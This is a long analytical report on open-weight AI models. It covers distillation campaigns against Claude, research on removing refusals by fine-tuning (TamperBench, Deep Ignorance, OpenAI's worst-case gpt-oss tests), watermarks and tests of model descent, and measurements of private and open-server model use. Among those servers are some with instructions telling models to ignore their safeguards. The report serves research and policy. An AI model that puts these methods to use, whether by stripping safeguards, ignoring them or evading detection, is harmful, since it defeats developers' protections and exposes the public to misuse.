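The five totals in Anthropic's September report add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February figure. Distillation may have grown that much, or Anthropic may have become better at recognising it. The February report gives no dates for its counts, and the September counts cover periods from 14 days to three months, so nobody can calculate a growth rate from them.

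By the time a host can count an exchange, it has usually answered it, so Alibaba's total measures both how much Anthropic eventually saw and how much went out before Anthropic stopped it. The total averages about 1.6 million exchanges a day over three months, and the campaign peaked at nearly 3 million a day, enough to pass the February total in under six days. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly resumed from another. Some of the answers may have been of little use, because Anthropic has changed how Claude presents its reasoning to spoil it for training, but Anthropic does not say how many.

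The campaigns' size probably helped Anthropic notice them. Anthropic says that a single prompt can look harmless, and that the pattern becomes visible when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of similar prompts aimed at the same skill. The s1 researchers needed only 1,000 questions, which would hardly stand out among a busy company's ordinary requests. The known campaigns are therefore likely the largest, and the counts cannot show how many small ones there were.

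Some distillation may leave no suspicious requests. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought exchanges between Claude and other people from data vendors and trained on them. Anthropic's logs would list these exchanges under the users who first asked the questions, many of whom did not know that anyone was selling their conversations. Contracts that bar a host from keeping prompts and replies would also hide patterns of suspicious requests.

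Anthropic found MiniMax's distillation campaign before the student model was finished, which is as good as detection is likely to get. Anthropic could ban the accounts and warn others, but it couldn't take back the roughly 13 million exchanges or stop MiniMax from using them.

### Why the counts do not measure borrowed ability

The number of exchanges, each a request and a reply, is an unreliable measure of how much a rival took, because many exchanges never become training examples. Anthropic attributes more than 3 million exchanges to Z.AI in ten days of June and says that most of them went into cleaning up answers Z.AI had already collected. Z.AI also had Claude grade other models' work. Alibaba used Claude to help build its training systems, and Moonshot used it to serve paying customers. These uses may well have helped the companies without transferring Claude's skills to the weights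 of their own models.

The effect of each example also varies widely. With 1,000 examples, the s1 researchers nearly doubled their student's score on a mathematics competition. DeepSeek used about 800,000 to make its R1 students, and the Alibaba count is almost 190 times larger. The gain to Alibaba's models was not necessarily proportional, because examples that repeat the same lessons add less and less. Gudibande and colleagues also found that the quality of the student mattered more than the quantity of imitation. Anthropic says that distillation brought significant gains in its own research with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. A large effect is therefore possible, but this is little evidence of how large it was in Qwen or Kimi.

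Moonshot launched K3 on 17 July, according to 李, and OpenAI observed Moonshot's burst of 16,000 requests a week later. Those requests can hardly have contributed to K3, though they might help a later model. Anthropic's counts for Moonshot begin before the launch, so the activity it counted could have influenced K3.

Similar outputs do not prove that one model was distilled from another. Researchers who compared K3's outputs with those of American models wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation", according to The Indian Express article *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?*.

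Anthropic nevertheless claimed in February that the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends in significant part on abilities extracted from American models. It used the claim to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which it has long supported and would hold back its competitors. Moonshot has an equally strong motive to credit its own engineers. Neither company has published a test that would tell the two explanations apart.

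The best test would compare two versions of the same rival model, trained identically except that one never saw the teacher's answers. Only the rival could run it, and it has little reason to. An outside laboratory could run a similar test with an open-weight student and a known number of exchanges, which would at least give a range for the gain. Anthropic watched MiniMax's campaign before the model came out, so it could also check whether the released model improved most in the skills the prompts had targeted. That comparison would tend to understate the effect, because better reasoning also raises scores on subjects the prompts didn't cover.

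## Experiments on safeguards and identifying marks that stay in the weights

A developer cannot patch downloaded copies of its model or enforce filters on them, so any protection meant to last must be in the weights at release.

A model may have learned to refuse dangerous requests it could help with, or it may never have learned the dangerous ability at all. Tampering, which means altering the weights after release, threatens both protections. Removing a refusal is usually quick because the model already has the ability, whereas an ability it lacks has to be taught. Researchers test both protections by training the model further on harmful material and measuring how much training it takes to undo them, usually in steps. In each step, the software runs the model on a batch of examples and adjusts the weights once.

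### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers can keep a model ignorant of biology that could bear on weapons by removing documents about it from the training data. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, one on a full collection of text and the others on filtered versions. Software searched every document for listed terms, and the strictest filter removed every document flagged, about 8% of those in the main phase of training. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the documents flagged in the final phase and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

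The researchers tested the models' knowledge with questions about related but harmless biology. A model can score 46% on the public version of this test by always choosing the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that harder version. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

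The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose safeguards were added after the main training. Circuit breaking, one of those later safeguards, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. Even training on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly undid it, but the same text did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. Companies often train downloaded models on their own documents, and could remove a fragile safeguard without meaning to.

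Filtering failed when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt. They prepared 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the text.

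How much this failure matters depends on what the user could do without the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for the right paper can also read it unaided. However, human experts search the web more effectively than other people do, and Casper and colleagues suggest that models with expert knowledge may also search better. They knew of no direct test of this in large models. The experiment also made the attacker's task easier, because each abstract contained the answer. In a real project, someone would have to find many documents, notice which were wrong and fit them together.

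Filtering training data seems to work better against dangerous knowledge than against bad behaviour. In earlier experiments, models trained without abusive and other harmful text were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, which a developer can remove, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive. Hacking may be harder to filter than biology, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, though Casper and colleagues list this as an open question.

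### Whether the protection grows with the model

The *Deep Ignorance* models were small and not very capable. The researchers had a limited budget and stopped training once the models passed 50% on the public biology test. Two studies from 2026 examine how the effect changes with model size.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens inside them. Removing tokens reduced medical ability just as much and did less harm to the models' ability in biology. The effect grew with model size. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction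 was about 1/30.

Rathi and Radford found that their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did. For medicine, this result goes against some researchers' earlier worry that a model must understand a danger before it can learn to refuse requests about it.

The second study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. It covers models that learn from protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. Biologists use these models in research, and developers typically publish the weights. The developers of two well-known ones, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, had already left many viruses out of the training data as a precaution. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of 8 million to 3 billion weights on data with and without viral proteins.

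Filtering again had more effect on larger models. As the models grew, the filtered ones gained only 36% as much skill as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Most of the lost skill was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while the family that includes influenza showed almost no loss. A developer who checked only the average across viruses could believe that a filter worked on viruses where it had little effect.

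The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing proteins. Even the largest recovered fully for $47 to $79 of computing time. Retraining the 3-billion-weight model cost three to six times as much as retraining the 650-million-weight one. But the cost of each training step rises roughly in proportion to a model's size, so the larger model may not have needed much more retraining.

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that an attacker who had suitable text and knew how to train a model could undo the *Deep Ignorance* filter for about $50. Ten thousand steps is therefore far more training than earlier safeguards withstood, but still inexpensive for an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues accept this, noting that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They expect attackers to have more trouble getting good training text. In their own experiment, the harmless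 research material and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make. Attackers would find it harder to restore missing knowledge that is secret or scattered than knowledge that scientists already publish in an orderly form.

All these models are far smaller than the leading open-weight models of 2026. Maiwald and colleagues cite Roland and others, who found the same trend in language models of up to 5 billion weights. If the cost of recovery grew in proportion to size, restoring a protein model with 300 billion weights would cost about $8,000. This is a guess based on small models, but it suggests that size alone would not stop a well-funded group.

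A newer method tries to confine dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model during training, so that the developer can remove that part before release. One training run then yields two versions of the model. The developer could publish the version without that knowledge and offer the full version to vetted users on its own servers, where the developer would keep all three powers over the dangerous ability.

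### Training a model to resist tampering

Filtering must happen before or during the expensive main phase of training. Many developers would prefer to protect a finished model, and researchers have proposed dozens of methods. Some simulate attacks during training so that the model learns to keep refusing after a real one. Others try to erase knowledge or disrupt how the model uses it.

The inventors of these methods often report success against thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. Casper and colleagues conclude that when other researchers carry out the attacks, the best methods last for only several hundred training steps. The gap is smaller than it looks because each step can include many examples. At the 16 examples per step that O'Brien and colleagues used, 300 steps would cover 4,800 examples. The gap is still real, because outside testers have repeatedly broken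 methods designed specifically to resist tampering.

Researchers can't test a defence against every possible attack, so they have to choose which ones to try. The result can depend on the training text, the settings and the type of alteration. A defence trained against one kind of attack may do nothing against another. Most tests cover only further training, although merging, compression and distillation can also weaken safeguards.

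In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied the same nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, searching for the most effective settings in each case. They scored each altered model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, because a model that answers every request but has lost its abilities is of little use to a criminal. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

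The 21 models included five versions of Meta's Llama 3 with published defences. The most resistant had a worst score 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but its defence had reduced its score on the general knowledge test from about 45% to about 18%, even before any attack. Few people would choose to download such a model when the undefended version is free.

Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied them to three models. None held against full-strength attacks. They then tuned two of the defences against a much weaker attack, and one of the two cut a model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. This helps to explain the gap that Casper and colleagues describe, because someone who designs a defence with a weak attacker in mind can report a true result that is little evidence of how the defence would perform against a determined one.

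Larger models did no better in preliminary tests. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 0.86 after tampering, and its relative with 8 billion scored 0.81. A Llama model with 70 billion scored 0.93, and its smaller relative scored 0.83. Size may make missing knowledge harder to restore, but these results don't suggest that it makes refusals harder to remove.

*TamperBench* did not test filtered models, so O'Brien and colleagues' figure of 10,000 steps rests mainly on their own attacks. They say other attacks would probably recover more. The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Stephen Casper, for example, co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, *TamperBench* and the review that compares inventors' claims with outside tests.

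### Attacking a model before releasing it

A developer that cannot make its model resist tampering can at least test what a tampered version would do. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, its researchers assumed an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. By contrast, Zhang finds that developers routinely leave the attacker undefined, which makes their results hard to interpret or compare.

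OpenAI's team first trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. The team then used the company's own training methods to make the model as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking.

The altered model improved considerably in biology, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it had learned to use a web browser better. On one internal test, it scored one point above o3, then one of OpenAI's leading closed models, but it scored below o3 on the others. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than an open-weight model from DeepSeek.

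The extra training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. Neither the altered model nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The researchers attributed most of the failures to general faults, such as managing time badly or abandoning promising approaches, rather than to a lack of hacking knowledge.

OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the altered model did not reach the company's "High" risk level in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The result contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

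This test was much more demanding than asking the released model dangerous questions and counting its refusals, but it still has limits, several of which the researchers acknowledge. They had little training data, used simple tools, and did not put back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They also altered only their own model, so the comparison probably understates what attackers could do with rival models. Later training methods may fix general faults, such as poor time management, in the published weights. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

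The gpt-oss study also produced some evidence against data filtering. OpenAI had removed some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that the effect of filtering depends heavily on how a developer does it. Halving the data on a subject leaves plenty to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the subject. The two OpenAI models may also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the missing data.

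### Watermarks and tests of descent

Safeguards in the weights are meant to prevent misuse. Identifying marks could help people recognise a model after it has spread, which would replace a small part of what logs provide. Casper and colleagues review several methods.

A watermark in a model's output is a hidden statistical pattern. In a simple version, the software that generates text slightly favours a secret half of the vocabulary. In 200 tokens of ordinary writing, about 100 would come from that half. If 140 do, the excess is more than five standard deviations, and anyone who knows the secret can be confident that this software wrote the text. But someone who has downloaded the weights can run them with different software that doesn't add the pattern.

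A developer can instead build a mark into the weights. It might train the model to give an unusual reply to a secret prompt, or add a faint pattern of noise to the weights. These marks remain after changes to the software that runs the model, but changing the weights may remove them.

Even if a developer adds no identifying mark to a model, researchers can test whether another model was derived from it. Models trained separately start with different random weights and end up with unrelated ones, but a model made by further training an existing one keeps traces of the original. Researchers have built statistical tests for this, and have reconstructed family trees of models from their weights alone.

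| Method | What it can show | What usually happens after alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark added while generating text | That marked software produced a text | The user can switch it off |
| Watermark built into the weights | That a model, or its text, comes from a marked original | Further training, compression or merging can hide marks in the text. Some marks in the weights survive attempts at removal but remain vulnerable to distillation |
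| Test of descent | Whether two models share a training history | Most work covers further training of a single parent. Merged models remain an unsolved problem, and researchers have largely neglected distilled ones |

Distillation is difficult for all three methods because the student has its own weights, which may have a different layout from the teacher's. A test has to work from the two models' outputs instead. Casper and colleagues mention one recent method that might do this. A reliable version would help with disputes such as the one over Moonshot's Kimi K3.

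Comparing models is also hard to do at scale. Comparing two models takes little compute, but comparing every pair among 2,000 takes about two million tests, and users may upload thousands of models to Hugging Face in a day. With that many tests, even a small rate of false matches would produce many wrong accusations. People who want to hide a model's origin can also combine several alterations, and no standard test yet measures how well watermarks survive realistic combinations.

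Even a perfect method would identify only the model, as with Mistral's watermark in Miqu, and would not show what its user does with it. An investigator can check a text for a watermark only after obtaining the text, and people seldom publish the plans they most want to hide. To test whether one model descends from another, the investigator needs the suspect model's weights or at least the ability to question it. If someone runs a private copy and shares nothing, the investigator has no text to check and no access to the model.

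These methods therefore give a developer none of the three powers over a downloaded copy. But they could help a platform find renamed copies of a model it had agreed to remove, a charity learn which image generator made the abusive pictures it finds, and researchers estimate how far a family of models had spread.

A related technique lets a developer prove how it trained a model, for instance that it left certain data out. This could help a company that builds on someone else's weights check the developer's safety claims. The cryptographic proofs still require far too much computation for large models.

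### What developers say they do

Casper and colleagues also examined what developers report about these techniques. They took the ten organisations with the most model downloads on Hugging Face by 15 October 2025 and chose the most popular 2025 language model family from each. They searched each family's technical documentation for five kinds of safeguard.

| Safeguard | Model families whose documents mention it |
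|---|---|
| Selecting or filtering training data for safety | 6 of 10: Qwen3, Gemma 3, gpt-oss, Nemotron-Nano, Granite 3.3 and Phi-4 |
| Tests after deliberate tampering | 1 of 10: gpt-oss |
| Training to resist tampering | None |
| Release in stages | None |
| Watermarks, descent tests or other proof of origin | None |

The six mentions of data selection vary greatly. IBM devoted a section of its Granite report to the subject, while Alibaba and Google gave it one to three sentences. Some of the passages concern later safety training rather than the removal of dangerous material at the start, which is the method with the best evidence of resistance to tampering. The brief mentions also have too little detail for outsiders to judge whether a filter resembles the one in *Deep Ignorance* or the much weaker one in gpt-oss.

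A missing mention does not prove that a developer did nothing. Companies may keep safety work private to protect trade secrets or to avoid helping attackers, and the survey did not judge the quality of what they reported. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers may not use these techniques, may use them without saying so, or may lack versions that work. The *TamperBench* results make the last explanation plausible for tamper-resistant training, but they do not explain why nine of the ten report no tampering tests, since OpenAI had shown that a developer can run them.

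The survey is also a year old. The documentation for Z.AI's GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five safeguards, but the company later released GLM-5.3 in stages, so a survey of newer models might find more of them.

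## Measurements of how much AI use lies outside developers' view

Watermarks and tests of whether one model derives from another can identify a copy only after somebody has found it, so they cannot show how many other copies people run or how heavily they use them. No census of AI use exists, so researchers work from partial records such as traffic through a routing service, download counts, internet scans and surveys. These records count different things, and sometimes they don't even show the same models in use.

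### Traffic through OpenRouter

OpenRouter is a marketplace that lets programmers send requests to more than 300 models from over 60 providers. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed its records of more than 100 trillion tokens. Three of the five researchers work for OpenRouter and two for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They could see each request's model, provider and time, and the number of tokens in the prompt and reply, but not the text. By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens. Chinese open-weight models' share of weekly traffic rose from as little as 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025.

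This split did not last, though Aubakirova and colleagues had described it as an equilibrium. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a Bank of Italy paper, gives figures for three separate weeks. The "everything else" column below is Taboga's total minus the figures for the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All tokens (trillions) | Closed models of the four US laboratories | Everything else | Share of the four |
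|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 2.88 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 44.81 | 23% |

The four laboratories' closed models handled almost 40 times as many tokens in July 2026 as in January 2025, but their share of the total fell by 41 percentage points. Nearly all of that drop came in the last six months of the period. A developer can therefore read far more logs than before while covering a much smaller share of the traffic.

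Taboga describes his numbers only as estimates based on OpenRouter data and does not explain how he made them. They look plausible when compared with *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026), a web page that compiles the daily counts OpenRouter publishes. It reports traffic of about 6 trillion tokens a day in mid-June 2026, or roughly 42 trillion a week. Among the ten largest laboratories, it shows closed models leading 60–40 in March and open models leading 60–40 by June. Because both sets of figures come from OpenRouter, their agreement makes Taboga's totals more credible but does not show that OpenRouter's customers are typical.

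The 77% of traffic outside the four laboratories' closed models includes use of every other company's closed models, so open-weight models accounted for at most 77% of traffic that week.

Open-weight requests sent through OpenRouter pass through the company and then a host, and either could log them. OpenRouter's records include the provider as well as the model, so the company could separate use on developers' own services from use on other hosts, but the one-third figure combines them. OpenRouter also uses software to label the subject of about 0.25% of prompts, from users who consent in exchange for a discount. Based on those labels, Aubakirova and colleagues report that more than half of open-weight use was role play and storytelling.

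The OpenRouter marketplace leaves out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, most large companies with their own contracts, and anyone who runs a model privately. Leaving out the main chat services makes open-weight models look more popular than they are, while leaving out private machines makes them look less popular. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that they cover a single platform but still call it a representative lens on AI use. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, decided against using OpenRouter to measure open-model use because its users and models are limited and its figures lean towards models that programmers cannot easily reach elsewhere. Their objection is persuasive, since someone who wants only ChatGPT has little reason to go through a marketplace. The investor Tunguz, who works from the same data, also describes open models as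 still a fraction of overall use.

OpenRouter carries a small but uncertain share of the world's AI traffic. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) puts it at 1 to 2% of all tokens but gives no source. If that is right, the 41-point fall in Taboga's figures would change the four laboratories' share of world use by less than one percentage point.

The measured share of AI use that involves open models also depends on the unit of measurement. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, says that open models account for roughly a third of real-world AI use but only 4% of the revenue. According to Carey, in *Mozilla Report*, Mozilla analysed OpenRouter's 100-trillion-token dataset, so its estimate of a third is probably not independent of OpenRouter's. If an analyst used revenue instead of tokens in the coverage formula, almost all use would appear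 to involve closed models.

### What a download counts

OpenRouter does not record the use of private copies, but most of these copies began as a download. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, people and programs had downloaded them 2.04 billion times, six times the total a year earlier. Chinese models accounted for 1.15 billion of these downloads and American models for 723 million.

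Hugging Face's download totals can greatly overstate or understate how much a model is used. The site counts any request for a model's files as a download, so the automated tests that can inflate LLaMA's figure also inflate these totals, especially for small models. But a company can download a model once, store it, and serve it to any number of customers. Cloud services also keep their own copies, and some people download from other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope.

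Download counts can far exceed the number of running copies. Lambert and Brand report 24.8 million downloads of DeepSeek R1 by 23 May 2026. The full model is the same size as DeepSeek V3, which needed about $256,000 worth of chips to run at early 2025 prices. If every download had gone to a separate machine with those chips, the chips would have cost more than $6 trillion in total. Most of the downloads must therefore have been repeats, automatic fetches or copies that nobody ran at full size.

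Lambert and Brand argue that downloads nevertheless follow the same trends as other evidence of use. The trends match for countries, since Chinese models overtook American ones by both measures in the summer of 2025, but they match less well for individual developers. Meta's Llama models had 476 million downloads by March 2026, more than any family except Alibaba's Qwen, but from August 2025 they were absent from OpenRouter's monthly list of the ten most-used open models. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash came out in December 2025 and accounted for 27.2% of the tokens on that list in January 2026, without a comparable number of downloads.

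Model size explains part of the mismatch. A model with 309 billion weights, like Xiaomi's, is expensive to run, so most people who want it will pay a host. Small models fit on ordinary computers, and about 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand count are of models with fewer than 10 billion weights. Downloads are therefore better evidence of private use than OpenRouter's figures, but they mostly reflect private use of weak models. If the coverage calculation includes only models nearly as capable as the leading closed ones, most of the 2.04 billion downloads are excluded.

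Longpre and colleagues had access to more detailed records because several of them work at Hugging Face. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads. That left 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025, including models for images and speech. The average model downloaded in 2025 had about 20 billion weights, but the median had 406 million, because a minority of users with powerful hardware pulled the average up.

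Many users get their copy of a model from someone other than its developer. Among models created in the year to August 2025, three groups that convert other people's models into more efficient formats accounted for more than 22% of downloads. When a developer corrects a model, these users get the new version only after somebody has converted it. Hugging Face (2026) publishes a separate survey of model sharing, based mainly on activity on its site.

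### Servers that answer strangers

Internet scans can find some of the machines that run downloaded models. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a search for computers running Ollama, a free program for using language models on one's own hardware. By default, Ollama answers only requests from the same computer, so outside scans cannot detect it, but its owner can open it to the whole internet by changing one setting. Over 293 days, SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, and Censys, which scans the internet continuously, found 175,108 of these open servers in 130 countries. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a little over 30% were in China.

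Far fewer servers were running at any one time. The researchers saw 36% of the servers only once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for roughly three-quarters of all sightings. Censys' *Ollama Drama*, a separate count, found about 10,600 servers. More than a quarter of those did not use Ollama's usual port, the numbered channel on which a program receives connections, so a search limited to that port would have missed them.

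Even 175,108 is far too low a count of private machines, because it excludes everyone who kept Ollama's default setting and everyone who used a different program. Nobody knows how many hidden machines there are for each open one. People who open their servers to the internet may also differ from those who do not, perhaps because they are more careless or are running a service for other people.

The servers mostly ran modest models. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion weights, found on 26% of servers, and most copies were heavily compressed to fit on ordinary hardware. But nearly half of the servers offered models that could use tools, for example to run code or contact other systems. An attacker who can send instructions to such a server may be able to use those tools as well as generate text.

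SentinelLABS also found at least 201 servers, about one in 870, with a standard set of instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. The researchers could see these instructions only where the server exposed them, and the count does not cover models whose weights someone had altered to remove refusals. The count is therefore a minimum for one kind of unrestricted model and is weak evidence of how many users want one.

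When a server is open, strangers may also use the model running on its owner's machine. A spammer could generate messages on someone else's computer, and the owner would pay for the electricity. The owner could keep logs, but many of these servers do not even require a password. Investigators who notice the traffic may be unable to find the owner, since SentinelLABS could not classify the network of nearly one server in five. SentinelLABS concludes that no central action could turn all these machines off.

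### What developers say they use

A survey can reach people whose machines scans would miss. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports on 1,494 software developers worldwide who were adding AI to their applications. The research firm ran the survey in May 2026 with Mozilla, which promotes open models. Among respondents, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both.

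Of the developers who used open models, 51% ran them in production, meaning in software already in service, compared with 63% for closed models. These rates imply that about 40% of everyone surveyed had an open model in production and about 45% had a closed one. The gap was widest in large companies. Among professional developers, the production rate for closed models rose from 54% in small businesses to 73% in organisations with more than 1,000 employees, while the rate for open models rose only from 53% to 57%.

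These percentages count developers, so a person testing a model on a laptop counts as much as one whose software serves a million customers. They also do not separate open models that developers run themselves from those they use through a hosting company. The respondents' complaints about deploying and scaling models, keeping them up to date, and managing the machines and their cost suggest that many do at least some of the hosting themselves. Few complained about the models' performance.

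Companies that rent out hardware could fill part of this gap. BriefGlance's *AI's Reality Check* describes a report by Runpod, which rents out graphics processors. Runpod tallied the models its customers run, and Qwen was the most popular, ahead of Llama. Such a company may know which model a customer has installed without seeing any prompts, so it could help count use that nobody else can observe. But one company's customers are no more typical than OpenRouter's.

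### How quickly people take up new versions

A developer's ability to patch a model is more useful if people running downloaded copies choose to install the corrections. The best measure of whether they do would be the share of current use that involves versions developers have already replaced. No one has published that share, but Lambert and Brand's list of cumulative downloads to 23 May 2026 allows some comparisons.

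| Earlier version | Downloads (millions) | Later version | Downloads (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 58.7 | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 24.8 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.5 | DeepSeek V3-0324 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.3 | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 44.5 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 5.0 | Mistral Large 2411 | 4.9 |

The earlier version has more downloads in all five pairs, but it had also been available for longer, and the totals do not show when the downloads took place. Even if every DeepSeek R1 user had moved to the new version the day it came out, the old version's total would still include all its previous downloads.

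The ten most downloaded models with 7 to 9 billion weights had 649.5 million downloads between them. About 52% of these were of models whose developer also has a newer generation on the list. This broader figure has the same problem, because it includes downloads from when those models were the latest available. The share of downloads that went to an already outdated version must therefore be smaller, by an unknown amount.

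Monthly download counts would help, but Longpre and colleagues found that automatic software inflates the figures for old models. For example, the testing system for vLLM, a program for running models, regularly downloads OPT-125M, an old and very small model that hardly anyone uses. To remove such noise, the researchers counted only downloads made within a year of a model's creation. That is reasonable for measuring popularity, but it also excludes downloads by people who still use old models.

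SentinelLABS' scans give more direct evidence because they show what was installed on working machines. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 held the top three places whether the researchers counted sightings, servers or days online. Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025 and Alibaba released Qwen3 the following month, yet the older families kept their positions in scans that continued until December. Each label may cover several releases. Owners also tend to collect models, with the average rising from three to four per sighting during the study, so an old model on a server may be one that its owner no longer runs. Still, these results and the survey respondents' complaints about maintenance are consistent with slow, partial adoption of new versions.

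None of the later versions in the table was an emergency safety correction. People might install such a correction faster, or they might avoid it if it made the model refuse more requests. There is no evidence in the available data that people using downloaded models switch versions as fast as OpenAI switched GPT-4o users when it reversed its update.

### Why no one can give a range for invisible use

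Each of these figures fits only partly into the four hosting arrangements.

| Figure | Closed model, hosted | Open-weight model on its developer's service | Open-weight model on another host | Copy on the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.19 trillion tokens a week through OpenRouter, closed models of four US laboratories | A small part of the total | None | None | None |
| 44.81 trillion tokens a week through OpenRouter, everything else | Some, from other companies | Some | Some | None |
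| 2.04 billion downloads | None | Almost none | One download may serve many customers | Included, mixed with automatic fetches |
| 23,000 persistent open servers | None | None | A few may serve customers | A small, visible part |
| 40% of surveyed developers with an open model in production | None | Some | Some | Some |

The last column covers use that no host can see, but none of its figures measures use. Download figures count file deliveries, scans count machines, and the survey counts people without recording where their models run. To calculate a share, a researcher would need the number of tokens that private machines process and the number that all models process. Neither figure exists. The companies that run the largest chat services could publish their part of the total, but nobody can publish the figure for private machines.

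If each of the 23,000 persistent servers wrote 30 tokens a second without stopping, they would produce roughly 0.42 trillion tokens a week, less than 1% of OpenRouter's weekly total in July 2026. Matching OpenRouter would take about 3.2 million such machines. This comparison understates private use in two ways, since OpenRouter also counts the tokens in prompts, and one powerful company server can do the work of a great many home computers. It also assumes that the machines run constantly, which overstates their output because few people use a model around the clock.

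Private machines probably process a small share of all tokens, and an even smaller share of those from the most capable models, which few people can afford to run. This estimate is a judgement about hardware, and it can't provide upper and lower bounds. The share could be larger if a few hundred large companies run models in their own data centres, which neither scans nor download counts would reveal. Private machines could also account for a larger share of harmful use than of tokens, but no count of harmful use exists.

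The share may also be changing quickly. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes agents that run on people's own computers as a large and mostly ignored market for open models, "a sort of dark matter". These agents can send requests to a model for hours without anyone watching, whereas a person types a few questions a day. If many owners leave them running overnight, the assumption that machines never stop will become more realistic.

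## Measurements of how far open-weight models trail closed ones

Published estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in capability range from about two to ten months, depending on the test, the models and the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another.

### Subtracting one date from another

The lag is the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model reaching a given score on a test. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmark tests. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score by 18 November 2025, so K2.6 was at least 153 days behind, or about five months.

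That figure applies to the day of release. The lag then grows by a day every day until somebody publishes better weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index to compare Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Fable 5.1, the first public closed model to match it. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November 2026, and had grown to 93 days by 3 December.

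Epoch AI's averages include this waiting time. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. The lag averaged four months, up from the three months Epoch AI had found for January 2023 to October 2025. The newer period is only five months long and contains few major releases, so the increase is weak evidence that closed developers are pulling ahead.

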